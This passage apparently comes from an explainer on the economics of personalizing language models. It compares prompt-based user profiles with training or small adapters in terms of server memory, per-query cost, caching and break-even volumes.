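Prompts also take up memory on the server. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores two sets of 1,024 numbers in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 131 kilobytes per token, or 76 megabytes for a 581-token profile while it is in use. The profile's text takes only a few kilobytes, so an operator can easily store millions of profiles.

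### When cost decides the choice

Prompting is usually cheaper when many users each ask few questions. If Ben asks 200 questions a year, his profile costs about 93 cents on Fable 5.2, even without caching. Paying him for an hour of ratings would cost more than ten times as much. Training becomes more attractive if the developer can collect ratings for free during normal use, or if a model trained on other people's data already suits Ben.

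Caching saves the most when a few groups each send many queries, because everyone in a group can share the same prompt. Heavy use also seems to favor training, since each group can spread the fixed cost over many queries. But at ten million queries, a fully cached 581-token prompt costs about $1,160 on Fable 5.2, far below the $20,000 assumed for training. Training is more competitive when the prompt is long. With 20,000 tokens of demonstrations, the same number of queries would cost $40,000 even if every request read them from the cache, and training would pay for itself after five million queries.

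A developer who can't change a model's weights can either prompt it or train another model, which may be less capable. When the model runs on a phone, the user doesn't pay per token, but a long profile in the prompt slows every response, so a small adapter may be better even for one person.
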